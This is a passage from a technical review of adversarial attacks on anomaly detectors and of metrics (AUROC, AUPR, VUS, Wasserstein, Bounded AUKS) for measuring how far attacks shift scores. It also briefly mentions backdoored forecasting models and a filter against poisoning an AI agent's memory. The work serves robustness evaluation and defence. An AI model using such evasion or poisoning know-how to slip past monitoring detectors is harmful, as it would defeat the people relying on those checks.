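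The attack lowered the detector's F1 most on SMD. But if false alarms caused the whole drop, SMD had the smallest rise in false positive rate of the three datasets and the lowest rate under attack. Its F1 fell so far because only 4% of its points are anomalous.

False alarms seem the more likely explanation, since the attacks were built to increase the error. The appendix supports this for SMD, where Tariq and colleagues report many false positives, more under PGD than under FGSM. MTAD-GAT's forecasts and reconstructions were also close to the true values before the attack, drifted away under FGSM, and became even more chaotic under PGD. But false alarms don't explain the drop in predicted anomalies on MSL.

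Point adjustment could complicate the picture further, because adjusted F1 can hide most misses. Tariq and colleagues don't state whether they used it.

Black-box attacks also lowered MTAD-GAT's F1. Under PGD it fell to 0.727 on MSL, 0.815 on SMAP and 0.749 on SMD.

### Attacks that left the scores almost unchanged

The main experiments used an L∞ budget, which limits the change to each reading separately. Tariq and colleagues also attacked MSCRED with an L1 budget, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, and an L2 budget, which limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

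The L1 version of FGSM and the L2 versions of FGSM and PGD produced scores nearly identical to the clean ones. Sparse L1 descent, which concentrates its changes on a few values, still pushed the scores for the whole series above the threshold, though they covered a slightly smaller range than under the L∞ attacks.

Tariq and colleagues attribute the failures to optimisation, which is harder under L1 and L2 budgets. The size of the budgets may also have mattered. An L∞ budget of 0.1 lets an attacker change 3,000 readings by 0.1 each, which is a change of 300 in L1 terms and about 5.5 in L2 terms, so an L1 or L2 budget of 0.1 would be far stricter. The appendix doesn't give the budgets for these runs, so the results can't show which kind of attack is inherently weaker.

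Score plots are useful for failed attacks as well as successful ones. For MSCRED, the overlapping curves show that the scores barely moved, which an unchanged F1 could not have shown. But Tariq and colleagues judged the overlap by eye instead of calculating a shift statistic, so they could have missed a small change, and other researchers have no number to compare with their own results.

The results also don't show which detector design is most robust. MSCRED was tested only on synthetic data, CLMPPCA only on one satellite's data, and MTAD-GAT only on the other three data sets, so apparent differences between detectors may come from the data sets instead. The main experiments used a single budget, so they don't show how much smaller a change would have been enough. Tariq and colleagues wanted to include more detectors, but the code was often missing or outdated.

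None of the published F1 figures for the three detectors is below 0.49, so they don't account for the drop "to as low as 0%" claimed in the abstract. Figures of 0% do appear in a separate experiment on ordinary time series classifiers, where all five attacks took two networks from 100% to 0% on a data set called Coffee.

### What later work confirmed or changed

In *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues had already studied how intruders could use adversarial examples to hide their attacks from a detector. Tariq and colleagues believed that they were the first to demonstrate these vulnerabilities in anomaly detection, which is too strong given this earlier work.

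Later researchers have found the same weakness in other settings. Madabhushi and Dewri report that some attacks on forecasting detectors for power consumption evade detection and others trigger false alarms. In a master's thesis, *Adversarial Vulnerability Assessment of GNN-Based Anomaly Detection in Smart Home Environments*, Hadji (2026) tested evasion attacks on MTAD-GAT and on Deng and Hooi's graph-based detector. The attacks significantly reduced detection even when they changed sensor readings only slightly, and the two detectors differed in robustness. These tests provide some of the evidence missing from studies of attacks that only push scores up. But Hadji measures success by the fall in the detection rate, which again depends only on whether scores cross a threshold.

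Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026), in *Fortifying Time Series*, attacked COUTA, a newer detector. They capped the size of the attacker's changes using dynamic time warping distance, which aligns two series before comparing them and so tolerates small shifts and stretches. On MSL, the attack lowered COUTA's point-adjusted F1 from 0.896 to 0.694, so newer detectors are not necessarily safe.

The reported AUROC values show a difference that F1 misses. F1 fell by similar amounts on SMD (0.575 to 0.253) and on a water data set (0.516 to 0.240). AUROC fell from 0.938 to 0.698 on SMD, but only from 0.689 to 0.665 on the water data. This suggests that the attack badly disrupted the ranking of scores on SMD, whereas on the water data it mostly moved scores across the threshold without changing their order much.

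Hojjati and Armanfard (2026) made stable scores a training goal in *ARTA*. One network looks for small stretches of a normal series where a change would raise the anomaly score most, and the detector learns to keep its score low despite those changes. As random noise increased, ARTA's detection quality fell more slowly than that of rival detectors. They did not test FGSM or PGD or report how far the scores moved, so it is unclear how well ARTA would withstand the attacks that defeated MSCRED and CLMPPCA.

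Researchers working on satellite telemetry have also begun to study attacks during training. Engineers at the European Space Operations Center helped the organisers of a competition, *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* (2025), identify poisoned models as one of the main real-life threats. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later uses it to manipulate the model's predictions. The model may produce normal-looking errors on test data without the pattern, so evaluators could miss the attack even if they examine every error.

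## Do metrics without a threshold solve the problem?

A threshold-free metric does not depend on the operator's choice of τ, so it can register score changes that precision, recall and F1 miss. Researchers who attack image detectors mostly report AUROC. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of detectors for reinforcement learning, points out that AUROC, unlike F1, does not depend on the share of anomalies in the test set. But AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and an attack can change scores a lot without changing their order.

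### Shifting every score

AUROC stays the same if an attack adds the same constant to every score, because each anomaly still outscores the same normal inputs. It also stays the same if the attack doubles every score or applies any other strictly increasing function. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) lists this insensitivity among AUROC's limitations.

Suppose the scores of normal data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of anomalies follow one with mean 3.29 and the same standard deviation. AUROC is then Φ(3.29/√2) = 0.99, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. The deployed threshold is τ = 3.

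| Change to every score | AUROC | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.614 | 0.001 |
| +8 | 0.99 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| −4 | 0.99 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Adding 8 to every score sets off an alarm on every input, and subtracting 4 prevents all alarms. The operator could undo either attack by moving τ by the same amount, but would first have to notice the shift and work out its size.

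Unlike F1 at a fixed τ, AUROC shows whether a new threshold could restore detection. In the earlier example, where anomalies scored 3, F1 was 0.02 whether the attacker raised the normal scores to 1.1 or to 11. AUROC was 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

The effect on AUROC also depends on how many inputs the attacker modifies. If the attack adds 8 to a random half of the scores, AUROC falls to 0.75 because attacked normal inputs outscore untouched anomalies. If it adds 8 to every score, AUROC returns to 0.99, even though the false positive rate has doubled from 0.5 to 1.

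Equal AUROCs can hide large differences on clean data too. Salehi, Arya and colleagues (2020), in *ARAE*, compared two detectors of unfamiliar handwritten digits, both with an average AUROC of 97.5%. With thresholds set low enough to catch 99.5% of the anomalies, ARAE's false positive rate was less than half the other detector's in some cases. *Bounded AUKS* (2026) notes that even a detector with an AUROC of 1 can have a very narrow or a wide range of workable thresholds. For this reason, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, proposed a metric that penalises poor separation.

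### Changing the order far from the threshold

AUROC can also fall sharply when no alarm changes. Suppose the alarm threshold τ is 10, and 1,000 normal inputs score 1. Of 100 anomalies, 60 score 12 and raise alarms, while 40 score 3 and go unnoticed. If an attacker then raises the normal scores from 1 to 4, AUROC falls from 1.0 to 0.6, although the same 60 inputs raise alarms.

| Normal scores | AUROC | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
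|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.75 |

The operator sees exactly the same alarms after the attack. Before it, lowering τ to 2 would have caught every anomaly without a false alarm. Now any threshold low enough to catch the other 40 anomalies also flags all 1,000 normal inputs.

Swapping a normal input and an anomaly that are adjacent in the score ranking changes AUROC by the same amount wherever they rank, here by 1/100,000. *Resolving power* (2023) treats this as an advantage because it makes AUROC a neutral reference for comparing other metrics. It is less helpful to an operator with a fixed τ, because a swap across the threshold matters more to them than one far below it. *OOD-RL-Bench* therefore reports AUROC together with errors at the operating threshold and the delay before an alarm.

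### What an AUROC below 0.5 means

An AUROC below 0.5, the average for random scores, means that anomalies usually score lower than normal inputs. At 0.03, the scores still separate the two groups well, but in the wrong order. Reversing the scores would raise the AUROC to 0.97 on that test set, but it would also put inputs that had not been attacked in the wrong order, and an attacker who knew about the reversal could shift the scores in the opposite direction.

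How low AUROC falls depends on which inputs the attacker changes. In the bell-curve example, suppose an attack can move any score by 3:

| Attack | AUROC | Recall at τ = 3 | False positive rate at τ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.614 | 0.001 |
| Raises normal scores | 0.58 | 0.614 | 0.500 |
| Lowers anomaly scores | 0.58 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Both | 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.500 |

The attack is equally strong in the last three rows. Attacking only the normal samples or only the anomalies leaves the ranking slightly better than chance, while attacking both nearly reverses it. The two one-sided attacks have the same AUROC, but raising normal scores causes a large number of false alarms, while lowering anomaly scores makes the detector miss almost every anomaly.

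Attacking both normal inputs and anomalies severely tests the ranking, but few real attackers would want to do both. Someone trying to get a defective part past an inspection camera has no reason to make good parts look defective. *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (2025) reports separate AUROCs for attacks on normal inputs and attacks on anomalies, which makes the results easier to interpret.

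### Attacked AUROC for image detectors

ARAE, an autoencoder, is an early example of a detector trained to resist attack. At each stage of training, Salehi and colleagues used PGD to find small changes to normal images that moved the internal code as far as possible, then trained the network to keep the code stable and rebuild the original image. They tested ARAE by using PGD to increase the reconstruction error of normal images, with the digit 8 as the normal class. LSA is a rival autoencoder without this training.

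| | LSA | ARAE |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| ε = 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| ε = 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.76 |

LSA was slightly better on clean images, but at ε = 0.1 it scored altered 8s higher than untouched images of other digits in 83% of pairings. Salehi and colleagues ran the attack only with 8 as the normal digit and altered only the 8s, so the test doesn't show whether an attacker could disguise another digit as an 8.

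In *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection*, Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test, attacking both normal and anomalous images. Their own detector, COBRA, learns from normal images and from artificial anomalies made by heavily distorting normal images, for example by shuffling or erasing parts of them. It discards distorted images that a separate model still classifies as normal. Training pulls lightly altered and attacked copies of an image together in the network's internal representation and pushes each normal image away from its distorted version. COBRA gives a test image a high score if it resembles none of the normal training images.

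The attack was PGD with 1,000 steps and 10 random starts. These are the AUROCs on MVTecAD, a set of photographs of industrial products and surfaces, with ε = 2/255:

| Detector | Trained against attacks | Clean AUROC (%) | Attacked AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | no | 99.1 | 7.2 |
| ReContrast | no | 99.5 | 6.1 |
| DRÆM | no | 98.0 | 1.3 |
| ZARND | yes | 71.6 | 30.1 |
| COBRA | yes | 89.1 | 75.1 |
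| COBRA, standard training | no | 95.2 | 5.8 |

The last row shows that COBRA's robustness depends on its training against attacks, which lowers clean AUROC by about six points. PatchCore's result also shows that an attacker needs only a small budget. The earlier test by Nafez and colleagues allowed four times the budget, 8/255, and lowered PatchCore's AUROC only a little further, to 3.9%.

Mirzaei and colleagues also adapted AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks on classifiers. One of its components needs a model with at least three outputs, and an anomaly detector has a single score, so they replaced that component with PGD. They report AUROCs for seven detectors that had no adversarial training, each on six data sets, and 31 of the 42 values are below 5%. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, PatchCore scored 2.5% and PANDA, another detector built on pretrained features,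 scored 1.2%. The results are labelled AutoAttack in the table's caption but Adaptive AutoAttack, a different attack, in the text, so it is unclear which attack produced them.

COBRA's resistance also has limits. On MVTecAD, its AUROC fell to 56.1% at ε = 4/255, 49.5% at 5/255 and 34.2% at 8/255. On Fashion-MNIST, a data set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, it was still 89.1% at 8/255. A single attacked AUROC is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the attack budget and the data set.

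Some of COBRA's figures are odd. Its AUROC on the carpet images in MVTecAD rose from 60.7% to 84.9% under attack. A competent attacker could have left those images alone, so either the attack moved some scores the wrong way or one of the figures is wrong. Capping the AUROC under attack at 60.7% for these images would lower COBRA's MVTecAD average only from 75.1% to 73.5%, so the main result would still hold.

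A stronger attack can also lower the AUROC of a detector that seemed fairly robust. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tests a defence that randomly shifts images. On MVTecAD at ε = 8/255, AUROC with this defence was 76.2% under 20-step PGD, but 67.1% under an attack that averaged gradients over ten random shifts.

Mirzaei and colleagues also report the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of anomalies, which is easier to relate to an operator's work. On MVTecAD, the attack raised this rate from 18.5% to 36.8% for COBRA, and from 41.6% to 99.7% for Transformaly, a detector without adversarial training. But this threshold is set using the attacked scores and their labels, which no operator has. The error rates could be quite different at a threshold set on clean data.

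### The precision-recall curve

AUROC can look excellent even when false alarms outnumber correct ones, because a small share of a large normal class is still a lot of inputs. The area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPR, is more sensitive to this. It adds up the precision at each threshold, weighted by the gain in recall:

AUPR = Σ precision(τₖ) · [recall(τₖ) − recall(τₖ₋₁)]

with thresholds running from high to low. Suppose 10 anomalies outscore all 990 normal inputs, so AUROC and AUPR are both 1. An attacker then raises 10 of the normal scores above every anomaly. AUROC falls only to 0.99, since 980 of the 990 normal inputs still score lower than the anomalies. AUPR falls to 0.33, because even the highest-scoring anomaly now comes behind ten false alarms.

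AUPR has the drawback of depending on the share of anomalies in the test set. Random scores have an AUPR close to that share, so an AUPR of 0.33 is good if 1% of inputs are anomalous and poor if half are. For a given test set, AUPR depends only on the order of the scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it.

### Tolerance for imprecise event boundaries

AUROC and AUPR score each time step separately, so an alarm one step before a labelled event counts as false. Labels are rarely that exact, and many detectors respond slightly early or late. In an electrocardiogram example in *VUS* (Boniol, Krishna and colleagues, 2025), a lag of a quarter of the event's length made AUPR vary between 0.75 and 0.50.

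*Volume under the surface* (VUS) gives partial credit for alarms near an event. The evaluator adds a buffer of b time steps on each side of the event. An alarm in the buffer, d steps from the event, counts as

√(1 − d/(2b))

of a correct alarm, and the remainder counts as a false one. With a buffer of 10 steps, an alarm 5 steps early is 0.87 correct and 0.13 false. Silence in the buffer does not count as a miss. The evaluator also multiplies recall by the share of events that have at least one alarm, then calculates the area under the curve for every buffer length from 0 to a maximum L and averages the areas. VUS-ROC uses the ROC curve and VUS-PR uses the precision-recall curve.

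Boniol and colleagues tested the measures by shifting scores in time, adding noise of up to 5% of the score range, and varying the share of anomalies from 1% to 20%. VUS and its single-buffer versions were significantly more stable than the older measures under time shifts and noise. VUS-PR still varied with the share of anomalies, as precision does.

This stability helps when the labels are imprecise, but it could hide the effect of an attack. If an attacker delays an alarm until just after the event, the operator cannot intervene in time, but VUS still gives partial credit. In *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, Sylligardos, Huang and colleagues (2026) constructed a detector that responded only before and after each event, never during it, and its VUS-PR was 0.64.

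Long buffers also inflate the scores of random detectors. On a benchmark of 870 series, random scores averaged a VUS-PR of 0.03 without a buffer and 0.16 with L = 128. The choice of L also changed which detectors ranked best. Detectors with sharp responses had an average rank of 3.0 at L = 2 and 11.6 at L = 128, while those with broad responses moved from 12.5 to 4.0. An attack that blurs a detector's response might therefore look harmful with a short buffer and mild with a long one. Sylligardos and colleagues propose choosing the buffer separately for each event and subtracting the score expected by chance, which reduces the random detector's average to 0.04.

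### Random detectors and repeated attempts

Lyu's July 2026 comparison of random scores with real detectors covered twelve metrics and tested the effect of repeated attempts. Each series had 41 random attempts, including white noise, random walks and randomly placed spikes. A metric counted as inflated on a series if the best attempt reached at least 90% of the best real detector's result. The table gives the share of the 250 series on which each metric was inflated. Affiliation F1 is a thresholded metric that rewards alarms close in time to an event, and PA%K is a form of point adjustment that applies only when alarms cover at least K% of the event.

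| Metric | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| AUROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| PA%K, K = 50 | 2% | 8% | 14% |
| AUPR | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% |

None of the replacements for point adjustment was badly inflated with a single attempt. When Lyu kept only the best of many attempts, affiliation F1 and the ROC-based metrics became heavily inflated, but most metrics based on precision and recall did not.

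AUROC is vulnerable because each of these series contains only one short event. A random walk changes slowly, so its score hardly varies during the event, and its AUROC is roughly the share of the series that scores lower than the event. That share could be almost anything from 0 to 1. The chance that at least one of ten random walks exceeds 0.9 is about 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, which is close to the 60% that Lyu found when ten of the 41 attempts were random walks. AUPR is much less likely to be high by luck, because the median share of anomalies was only 0.34%.

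The pattern was similar on some other data sets, but not all. On SMD, which contains server data, the real detectors did very well, and even the best of 41 attempts rarely matched them. On NAB, a mix of real and artificial series, VUS-PR was inflated on 25% of the series.

Lyu's results matter for tests of attacks, although Lyu did not attack any detectors. With a single event, AUROC can change a lot by chance, so a small drop after an attack is weak evidence of damage. An attacker can try many random starts and use the best one, so an evaluator should do the same when simulating an attack. But reporting only the training run in which the detector held up best would overstate its robustness.

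### Shifts that neither kind of metric registers

VUS adds a timing tolerance to AUROC and AUPR, but none of these metrics measures how far an attack moves a score. Boniol and colleagues define VUS for scores between 0 and 1. If an evaluator rescales the clean and attacked scores to that range separately, a constant shift between them disappears before VUS is calculated.

Reporting AUROC alongside recall and the false positive rate at the deployed τ reveals many of these cases, including the attack that added 8 to every score. It does not reveal the earlier attack that raised every normal score from 0.2 to 0.95, just below τ. No normal input scores higher than an anomaly, so AUROC stays at 1, as F1 did.

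## How is a shift in anomaly scores measured?

The attack that raised every normal score from 0.2 to 0.95 left both F1 and AUROC at 1, but an evaluator can see the change by comparing scores directly. Comparing the clean and attacked scores of the same inputs gives the *score shift*, which is 0.75 here, while comparing the scores of normal and anomalous inputs gives the *separation*.

### Shift and separation

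A robustness report needs both, because neither determines the other. Suppose all normal inputs score 0.2, all anomalies score 3.0, and τ = 1.

| | Normal score | Anomaly score | Shift, normal | Shift, anomalies | Separation | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.2 | 3.0 | – | – | 2.8 | 0 |
| Attack A | 2.2 | 5.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Attack B | 0.9 | 1.1 | +0.7 | −1.9 | 0.2 | 0 |

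Attack A sets off an alarm on every normal input without changing the separation between the two groups. Attack B changes no alarms but nearly eliminates that separation. A small shift doesn't prove that a detector is good, because a detector that gives every input a score of 0.5 has no shift but can't detect anything.

In *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (2021), an attack shifted the anomaly scores but left normal and anomalous images separated. The paper adds to an autoencoder a module that rebuilds its internal code from a few components learned from normal images. Even an attacked anomaly is then reconstructed to look like a normal image, so its reconstruction error is large. When the handwritten digit 0 was the normal class, a PGD attack raised the errors of the normal images, but a gap remained between them and the errors of the other digits. The paper reports AUROC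 and error histograms but no alarm rates at a fixed threshold, so the rise in normal errors could still have caused many false alarms.

The same paper also attacked one group at a time. These are the AUROCs on handwritten digits, averaged over ten choices of normal digit:

| | Both groups attacked | Normal only | Anomalies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.051 | 0.167 | 0.939 |
| Adversarial training | 0.357 | 0.745 | 0.753 |
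| Adversarial training and the new module | 0.706 | 0.905 | 0.881 |

The undefended autoencoder's AUROC was 0.964 without an attack. Attacking only the anomalies barely changed it, while attacking only the normal images nearly reversed the ranking. Adversarial training helped a great deal against attacks on normal images but made attacks on anomalies more effective, which the paper attributes to training on only normal images. Averaging the shift over both groups would obscure this difference, so it is better to report the shift separately for normal inputs and anomalies.

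### Four ways to measure a shift

Take five normal inputs and a false-alarm attack, again with τ = 1.

| Input | Clean score | Attacked score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 2.6 |

The false positive rate rises from 0 to 0.4. The per-input change in the last column measures the shift most directly, with a mean of 1.02 and a median of 0.7.

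An evaluator can also compare quantiles of the two sets of scores. The median rises by 0.7, from 0.2 to 0.9. Upper quantiles, such as the 95th or 99th percentile, are more informative about false alarms because τ usually lies in the upper tail of the normal scores. This example has only five inputs, so the nearest equivalent is the maximum, which rises from 0.4 to 3.0.

The other two measures compare whole distributions. Write A(θ) for the share of scores above a threshold θ, which is the alarm rate at that threshold. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic and the 1-Wasserstein distance are then

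KS = max over θ of |A_attacked(θ) − A_clean(θ)|

W = ∫ |A_attacked(θ) − A_clean(θ)| dθ

KS is the largest change in the alarm rate at any threshold. It is 1 here, because a threshold of 0.5 would pass every clean score and flag every attacked one. W adds up the changes over all thresholds. It equals the average distance between paired scores when both sets are sorted from lowest to highest, and here that is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.8 + 2.6)/5 = 1.02.

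The measures respond differently to other attacks on the same five inputs:

| Attacked scores | False positive rate | Change in median | KS | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 | 1.02 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 30 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 | 6.42 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 3.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.52 |

KS reaches its maximum of 1 once every attacked score exceeds every clean score, so it is the same in the first three rows. If the clean scores are tightly packed, even a tiny shift can take it to 1.

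Saturation matters less when KS is used only to detect a change. *Power-Grid Controller Anomaly Detection with Enhanced Temporal Deep Learning* (2018) uses KS to compare a controller's recent reconstruction errors with a reference set, and small changes to the control code produced large KS values. *Test-time Detection and Repair of Adversarial Samples via Masked Autoencoder* (2023) applies a KS test to the reconstruction losses of clean and attacked images. Both papers use KS to detect changes, and a large value does not measure damage. With 10,000 independent scores in each sample, a KS of about 0.02 is statistically significant at the 5% level.

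W keeps growing as the two sets of scores move further apart. *VeriX-Anon* (2026), a paper on checking outsourced data processing, uses W partly because it has the same units as the values compared and responds to changes that leave the mean and variance the same. Unlike Kullback–Leibler divergence, W is also defined when the two sets of values do not overlap.

However, a single outlier can dominate W. In the original example, input 5 accounts for 2.6 of the total movement of 5.1. Raising its attacked score from 3.0 to 30 multiplies W by more than six without causing another false alarm. The median, by contrast, can be too insensitive to outliers. It doesn't change in the last row of the table, although one input in five now raises an alarm.

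### Adding a direction

W is never negative, so it doesn't show whether scores rose or fell. A signed version comes from research on models that grade the quality of pictures. Antsiferova, Abud and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics*, attacked 15 such models to make them give higher grades. They multiplied W by the sign of the change in the mean:

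signed W = W · sign(mean attacked score − mean clean score)

The formula applies unchanged to anomaly scores, but the meaning of the sign depends on the attack. A positive value means the attacker made progress in a false-alarm attack on normal inputs, while a negative value means progress in an evasion attack on anomalies.

The sign of signed W depends only on the change in the mean, so an outlier can reverse it. Suppose five anomalies score 3.0. An evasion attack lowers four of them to 0.5 but accidentally raises the fifth to 15. The mean rises from 3.0 to 3.4 and signed W is +4.4, so the attack looks like a failure. Yet four of the five anomalies no longer raise an alarm at τ = 1. Reporting the share of scores that rose and the share that fell avoids this problem.

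### Dividing by the margin

W also depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by 100 multiplies W by 100, even though the detector makes the same decisions if τ is also multiplied by 100. So a shift of 1.02 in one detector can't be compared with a shift of 1.02 in another.

One solution is to divide each input's change by its clean margin, the distance from its clean score to τ:

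relative change = (attacked score − clean score) / (τ − clean score)

For the five inputs, this gives 0.56, 0.63, 0.88, 1.14 and 4.33. Inputs with values above 1 crossed the threshold, so their share, 0.4, is the new false positive rate. The values below 1 show how close the other inputs came. The perturbation used up 88% of input 3's margin, so a slightly larger perturbation budget would probably have turned it into a false alarm.

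Inputs that start very close to τ have tiny margins and can produce very large ratios, so the median ratio (0.88 here) is a safer summary than the mean (1.51). Normal inputs that were already above τ have negative margins and need to be counted separately. For evasion, the equivalent ratio is the fall in an anomaly's score divided by how far its clean score was above τ.

Antsiferova and colleagues had no alarm threshold, so they rescaled each model's clean grades to run from 0 to 1 and then mapped all the models onto a common distribution. They also gave each model a robustness score, the average logarithm of the ratio of the largest possible change to the actual change. The ranking depended on which summary was used. MANIQA had the smallest average change, at 0.104, but META-IQA had the best robustness score even though its average change was 0.241. This is probably because averaging logarithms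 gives a lot of weight to images whose grades hardly moved.

### Why pairing matters

KS, W and the change in median do not depend on which clean score is paired with which attacked score. Suppose an attack makes two inputs swap scores of 0.2 and 3.0. Each input's score changes by 2.8, but the set of scores stays the same, so KS, W and the change in every quantile are 0.

If one input is normal and the other is an anomaly, the attacker has hidden a fault and caused a false alarm, but the total number of alarms is still one. Measuring the shift separately for normal inputs and anomalies reveals this swap. If both inputs are normal, only the per-input changes reveal the swap.

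The average signed change doesn't help, because +2.8 and −2.8 cancel. The three averages always fall in the same order:

|mean change| ≤ W ≤ mean of |change|

W can't exceed the mean absolute change, because W uses the pairing of clean and attacked scores that requires the least movement. All three are equal when every score moves in the same direction, as in the five-input example. A gap between them indicates that some scores rose while others fell.

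In the results of Antsiferova and colleagues, the mean change and signed W agree to three decimal places for 13 of the 15 models. For MANIQA, however, the mean change is 0.104 and signed W is 0.175. The gap probably comes from attacks that added one fixed pattern to every image. Two of the three such attacks clearly lowered MANIQA's grades, while the attacks tailored to each image raised them. The small average change that made MANIQA look robust therefore partly reflects attacks that lowered its grades instead of raising them.

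Measuring the change in each score is useful outside adversarial attacks too. In *When Identical Rows Disagree*, Deng (2026) tested how adding copies of existing rows to the training data affects detectors, and recorded the change in each score as well as in the ranking and AUROC.

### Bounded AUKS

Bounded AUKS is a measure of separation. It starts from the gap between recall r and the false positive rate f at a threshold θ. The ordinary KS statistic for normal and anomalous scores is the largest absolute gap, which has a drawback for this purpose: if an attack completely reverses the ranking, KS is still 1. *Bounded AUKS* therefore keeps the sign and averages the gap over a range of thresholds:

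Bounded AUKS = 1/(θ_U − θ_L) · ∫ [r(θ) − f(θ)] dθ, with θ running from θ_L to θ_U

A value of 1 means perfect separation throughout the range, random scores would give 0, and a negative value means that normal inputs tend to score higher than anomalies.

Without the bounds, and with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the integral is the mean anomaly score minus the mean normal score. It equals the Wasserstein distance between the two score distributions if r is at least as large as f at every threshold. If r is smaller than f over some range of thresholds, the integral is smaller than the Wasserstein distance.

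The bounds come from normal scores alone, as deployed thresholds usually do. The lower bound is

θ_L = median + α · MAD

where MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a score from the median. The paper sets α to 2. For heavy-tailed scores, this puts the false positive rate at the lower bound at very roughly 10% to 17%. The upper bound uses peaks-over-threshold, fitted to the top tenth of the normal scores, to estimate the level that only 1% of them exceed. The range therefore leaves out thresholds that would flood an operator with false alarms and thresholds so high that they would miss most anomalies.

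The paper tested ten detectors on MVTec AD and a similar set of product photographs, VisA, scoring every pixel. These are six of the results on MVTec AD, with each detector's rank among the ten in brackets:

| Detector | AUROC | AUKS without bounds | Bounded AUKS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinomaly | 0.985 (1) | 0.406 (3) | 0.833 (1) |
| PatchCore | 0.980 (2) | 0.353 (6) | 0.796 (2) |
| FastFlow | 0.974 (4) | 0.412 (2) | 0.757 (7) |
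| SuperSimpleNet | 0.965 (6) | 0.443 (1) | 0.767 (6) |
| EfficientAD-M | 0.958 (8) | 0.181 (8) | 0.771 (3) |
| STFPM | 0.947 (10) | 0.155 (9) | 0.635 (10) |

AUROC values span less than 0.04, while Bounded AUKS values span about 0.20. On VisA, the top four detectors were the same by both metrics, in the same order, but SuperSimpleNet ranked ninth by AUROC and fifth by Bounded AUKS.

A wider spread doesn't prove that a metric is better, and the paper offers little evidence that Bounded AUKS is better beyond comparing a few heat maps by eye. On photographs of cashews, three detectors had AUROC scores within 0.003 of each other, with Reverse Distillation last. Reverse Distillation ranked first on Bounded AUKS, and its heat maps looked the cleanest. The paper doesn't test whether detectors with a higher Bounded AUKS make fewer errors once an operator has set a threshold.

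The paper also includes no attacks. To use the metric for attacks, an evaluator would have to calculate the bounds from clean normal scores and keep them fixed. In the five-input example, the clean scores have a median of 0.2 and a MAD of 0.1, so θ_L is 0.4. If θ_U is set to 1 for simplicity and the anomalies all score 3.0, bounded AUKS is 1 before the attack and 0.27 after it. If the evaluator recalculates the bounds from the attacked scores, θ_L rises to 1.3, and the attacked value is 0.80 for any θ_U between 1.3 and 3.0. Most of the measured drop disappears because the bounds moved with the scores. Any rescaling of the scores must also stay fixed, for the same reason.

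Even with fixed bounds, a fall in Bounded AUKS could come from false alarms or from misses, so a report should give the averages of r and f over the range separately. In the example, average recall stays at 1 and the average false positive rate rises from 0 to 0.73. Bounded AUKS also stops changing once all the scores have left the range, so it can't replace a measure of shift.

### From a shift to a change in detection rate

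A small W limits how much the detection rate can change. Gowda (2026), in *MEMSAD*, proved a bound of this kind for a filter that screens text before an AI agent stores it in long-term memory. Gowda wanted to know how far the filter's detection rate could fall when it meets a new type of attack. The proof concerns only two distributions of scores, so it applies equally to clean and attacked scores:

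|change in detection rate| ≤ √(2 · g · W) + a term of order 1/√N

Here g is an upper limit on the density of both distributions, so no interval of width h contains more than a share g·h of the scores. The last term covers the error from estimating the threshold from N calibration scores. It drops out if τ is the same before and after the attack.

The condition on density is essential because it rules out clusters of nearly identical scores. Suppose 10% of anomalies score just above τ, all at practically the same value. An attacker can push them below τ by lowering their scores very slightly, so the detection rate falls by ten percentage points while W is almost 0.

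The square root comes from a geometric argument. If the detection rate at τ changes by D, the two alarm-rate curves are D apart at τ. Because the density is limited, this gap can only close gradually, so the area between the curves is at least D²/(2g). W is the total area between them, so D²/(2g) ≤ W, which rearranges to the bound.

This argument needs a density limit for only one of the two distributions. *Fundamentals of Stein's method* (2011), a survey of a technique in probability theory, already gives the inequality in that form. This matters for attacks because an evaluator can estimate the density of the clean scores, but an attacker may well pile up scores just below τ. If both densities are limited, as Gowda assumes, the gap between the curves can close only gradually on both sides of τ, and the same argument gives the tighter bound √(g · W).

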